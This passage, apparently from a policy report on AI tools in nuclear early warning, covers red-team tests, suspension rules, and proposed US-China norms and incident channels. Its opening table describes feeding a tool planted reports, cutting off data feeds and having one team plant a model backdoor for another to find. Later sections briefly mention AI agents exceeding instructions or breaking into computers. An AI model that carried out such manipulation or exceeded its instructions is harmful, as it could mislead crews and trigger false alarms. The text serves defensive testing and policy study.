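| Planted reports | Add false articles, recordings and ship positions to an unchanged sensor signal | The missile score changes, or copies of one story count as separate sources |
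| Missing data | Jam, delay or cut off one feed | The tool treats missing data as evidence that there is no attack |
| Hidden backdoor | Have one team plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and another search for it | The searchers cannot find it |
| Loss of the tool | Switch it off during an exercise | The crew cannot finish its report on time |

Testers should repeat the first five with tired crews and strict time limits. They should also run them on the existing process for comparison.

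Suppose the testers prepare 1,000 forged scenarios and give each to two crews of similar experience, one with the tool and one without. Ten scenarios fool both crews, 30 fool only the crew without the tool, and 15 fool only the crew with it. The existing process therefore fails 40 times and the new one 25 times. If the tool made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the tool would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. At ten minutes per scenario for each crew, the test would take about 333 crew-hours, which is a small effort for a warning system.

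The government would need a separate test for missed attacks. If crews using the tool recognized every one of 1,000 simulated attacks, testers could be 95 percent confident that the miss rate for attacks of that kind was below about 0.3 percent. A tool that resisted forgeries by rejecting too many real warnings would fail this test.

Passing once is not enough, because the model, the sensors and the adversary all change. The government should suspend the tool if any of these things happens:

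- Its picture differs from the sensor sites' records and nobody can explain why.
- It contributes to a serious false alarm or hides a real launch from the crew.
- The supplier changes the model, or the military adds a new sensor or data source, without repeating the tests.
- Investigators find that someone has tampered with the software or its training data.
- Crews can no longer do the work without it.
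- Someone connects its output to an automated response or uses it for a task that the review did not cover.

A gradual decline in crews' ability to catch forgeries is harder to notice. Trainers could send 20 new forgeries a month through a separate copy of the system and suspend the tool if crews missed six or more. If crews normally caught 90 percent, this rule would suspend a sound tool by chance about once every seven years. If their catch rate fell to 60 percent, the chance of suspension in the first month would be about 87 percent.

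The officer on duty should be able to switch the tool off immediately, but only an independent reviewer should be able to approve turning it back on. Under such a rule, NORAD would have switched to its backup computer after the six-second error of 28 May 1980, before the longer alerts in June.

### A norm against attacking nuclear systems

National tests cannot stop a rival from attempting a deception, but rules between countries might make such attempts less likely. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes rules that two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts proposed in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems. Tianjiao Jiang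 of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

These rules would help with an AI agent that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions. Without them, the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. But the rules would still permit a cyberattack ordered by a person, and they do not cover influence operations against the people who run nuclear forces.

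A broader norm would prohibit all cyber and influence operations against nuclear systems and personnel. Governments would probably resist it because they want to spy on each other's nuclear forces, and some of that spying makes them safer. An intelligence service that can tell a rival's exercise from preparations for war is less likely to raise a false alarm. Some satellites and networks also support both nuclear and conventional forces, a problem known as entanglement, so a ban covering all of them would also restrict attacks on conventional forces.

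States might find it easier to agree not to falsify warning data, impersonate nuclear commanders or forge nuclear alerts. Such an agreement would still let them collect intelligence, and each would have a direct interest in complying, because a rival that believes it is under attack may fire back. But a government could hire outsiders to produce a deepfake, or blame a third party for one, and its rival might never be able to prove who was responsible.

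### Sharing safety practice and reporting incidents

Rivals could also share the categories of forged input they use in tests, their methods for testing tired crews, or their rules for suspending a tool. They should not share the forgeries that succeeded, because those would show a rival how to deceive the system. Each side might suspect the other of describing tests it never ran, but a good test method is useful even if the country that shared it never uses it.

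An incident channel needs more preparation than a telephone line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger for using the channel. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

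For nuclear warning, the threshold should be low enough to include a failed forgery. If American officers found false data that appeared to show a Chinese launch, they could ask China about it before the same forgery appeared somewhere with weaker checks. They would have to ask without revealing how they had caught it. China could lie, so officers should treat its answer as one more piece of evidence.

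Cold War precedents are somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, whose role expanded in 2013 to include cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks, but the warning did not settle the dispute.

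China has no equivalent centre. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests China could create one and join the United States and Russia in an agreement to announce certain missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States. China has rejected calls for new agreements, but voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before it fired test missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

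Advance notice of missile tests would help crews recognize them, because even a perfect sensor would report a test as a real launch. But an adversary could announce a test to disguise an attack, so crews would still need to check that the missile's launch site, time and path matched the notice.

These arrangements can also fail when relations are bad. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. China suspended arms-control consultations with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Routine use might make a channel more durable, because staff on both sides would know the procedures and each other before a crisis began.

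### Verifying promises about software

Lin thinks limits on nuclear AI cannot be verified because satellites cannot show what a computer is doing. Pravda.Ru describes proposals that rely on hardware instead, such as one-way data links and two-key mechanical locks. A lock would be easier to inspect than a large AI model. But few governments would let a rival's inspectors into a nuclear command centre, and the inspectors could not rule out a second connection elsewhere.

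Some promises are easier to check than others.

| Promise | What a rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Announce missile launches | Whether each launch it detects matches a notice | The purpose of the launch |
| Answer the incident channel | How quickly staff reply to routine test calls | Whether the reply is true |
| Keep launch decisions under human control | Published doctrine and some exercises | What the software does |
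| Test warning tools with forged inputs | Published methods or a joint demonstration | The results for the real system |
| Do not forge warning data | Forgeries that it catches | Forgeries that succeed, and often who made them |

Rivals should start with launch notices and the incident channel, because each side can quickly tell if the other stops cooperating. War on the Rocks considers such measures more realistic than arms control for AI, because states are reluctant to reveal what their systems can do or to accept limits on a technology whose military value is still uncertain. Promises about human control are still worth making, but neither side should relax its own precautions because of them.

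### Why restraint can pay without a partner

A country that tests its warning software gets most of the benefit itself, whereas one that gives up missiles while its rival builds more may end up weaker. Suppose a country's own errors create a 2 in 100,000 chance each year that it will start a nuclear war by mistake, and testing would halve that chance. Its rival's errors add 1 in 100,000 if the rival is careful and 5 in 100,000 if it is reckless. Testing reduces the total risk by 1 in 100,000 in both cases, from 3 to 2 with the careful rival and from 7 to 6 with the reckless one.

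This calculation assumes that testing does not weaken the state's defences or make its rival more dangerous. That is reasonable for a state whose forces can survive a first strike and whose present warning system works, but it may not hold for a state that has few, vulnerable weapons and urgently needs better warning. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind may push states to automate more of their nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. A state in that position would probably gain more from making its forces harder to destroy than from skipping the tests.

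Self-interest does less to stop a state from hiding a real attack than from faking one. A state has good reason not to fake an attack by its own missiles, because the victim might retaliate. But a state that was planning a first strike, or feared it might have to make one, could benefit from blinding its rival's sensors or training the rival's software to ignore real missiles. The rival would have to protect itself against such interference even if both governments had promised not to attempt it.
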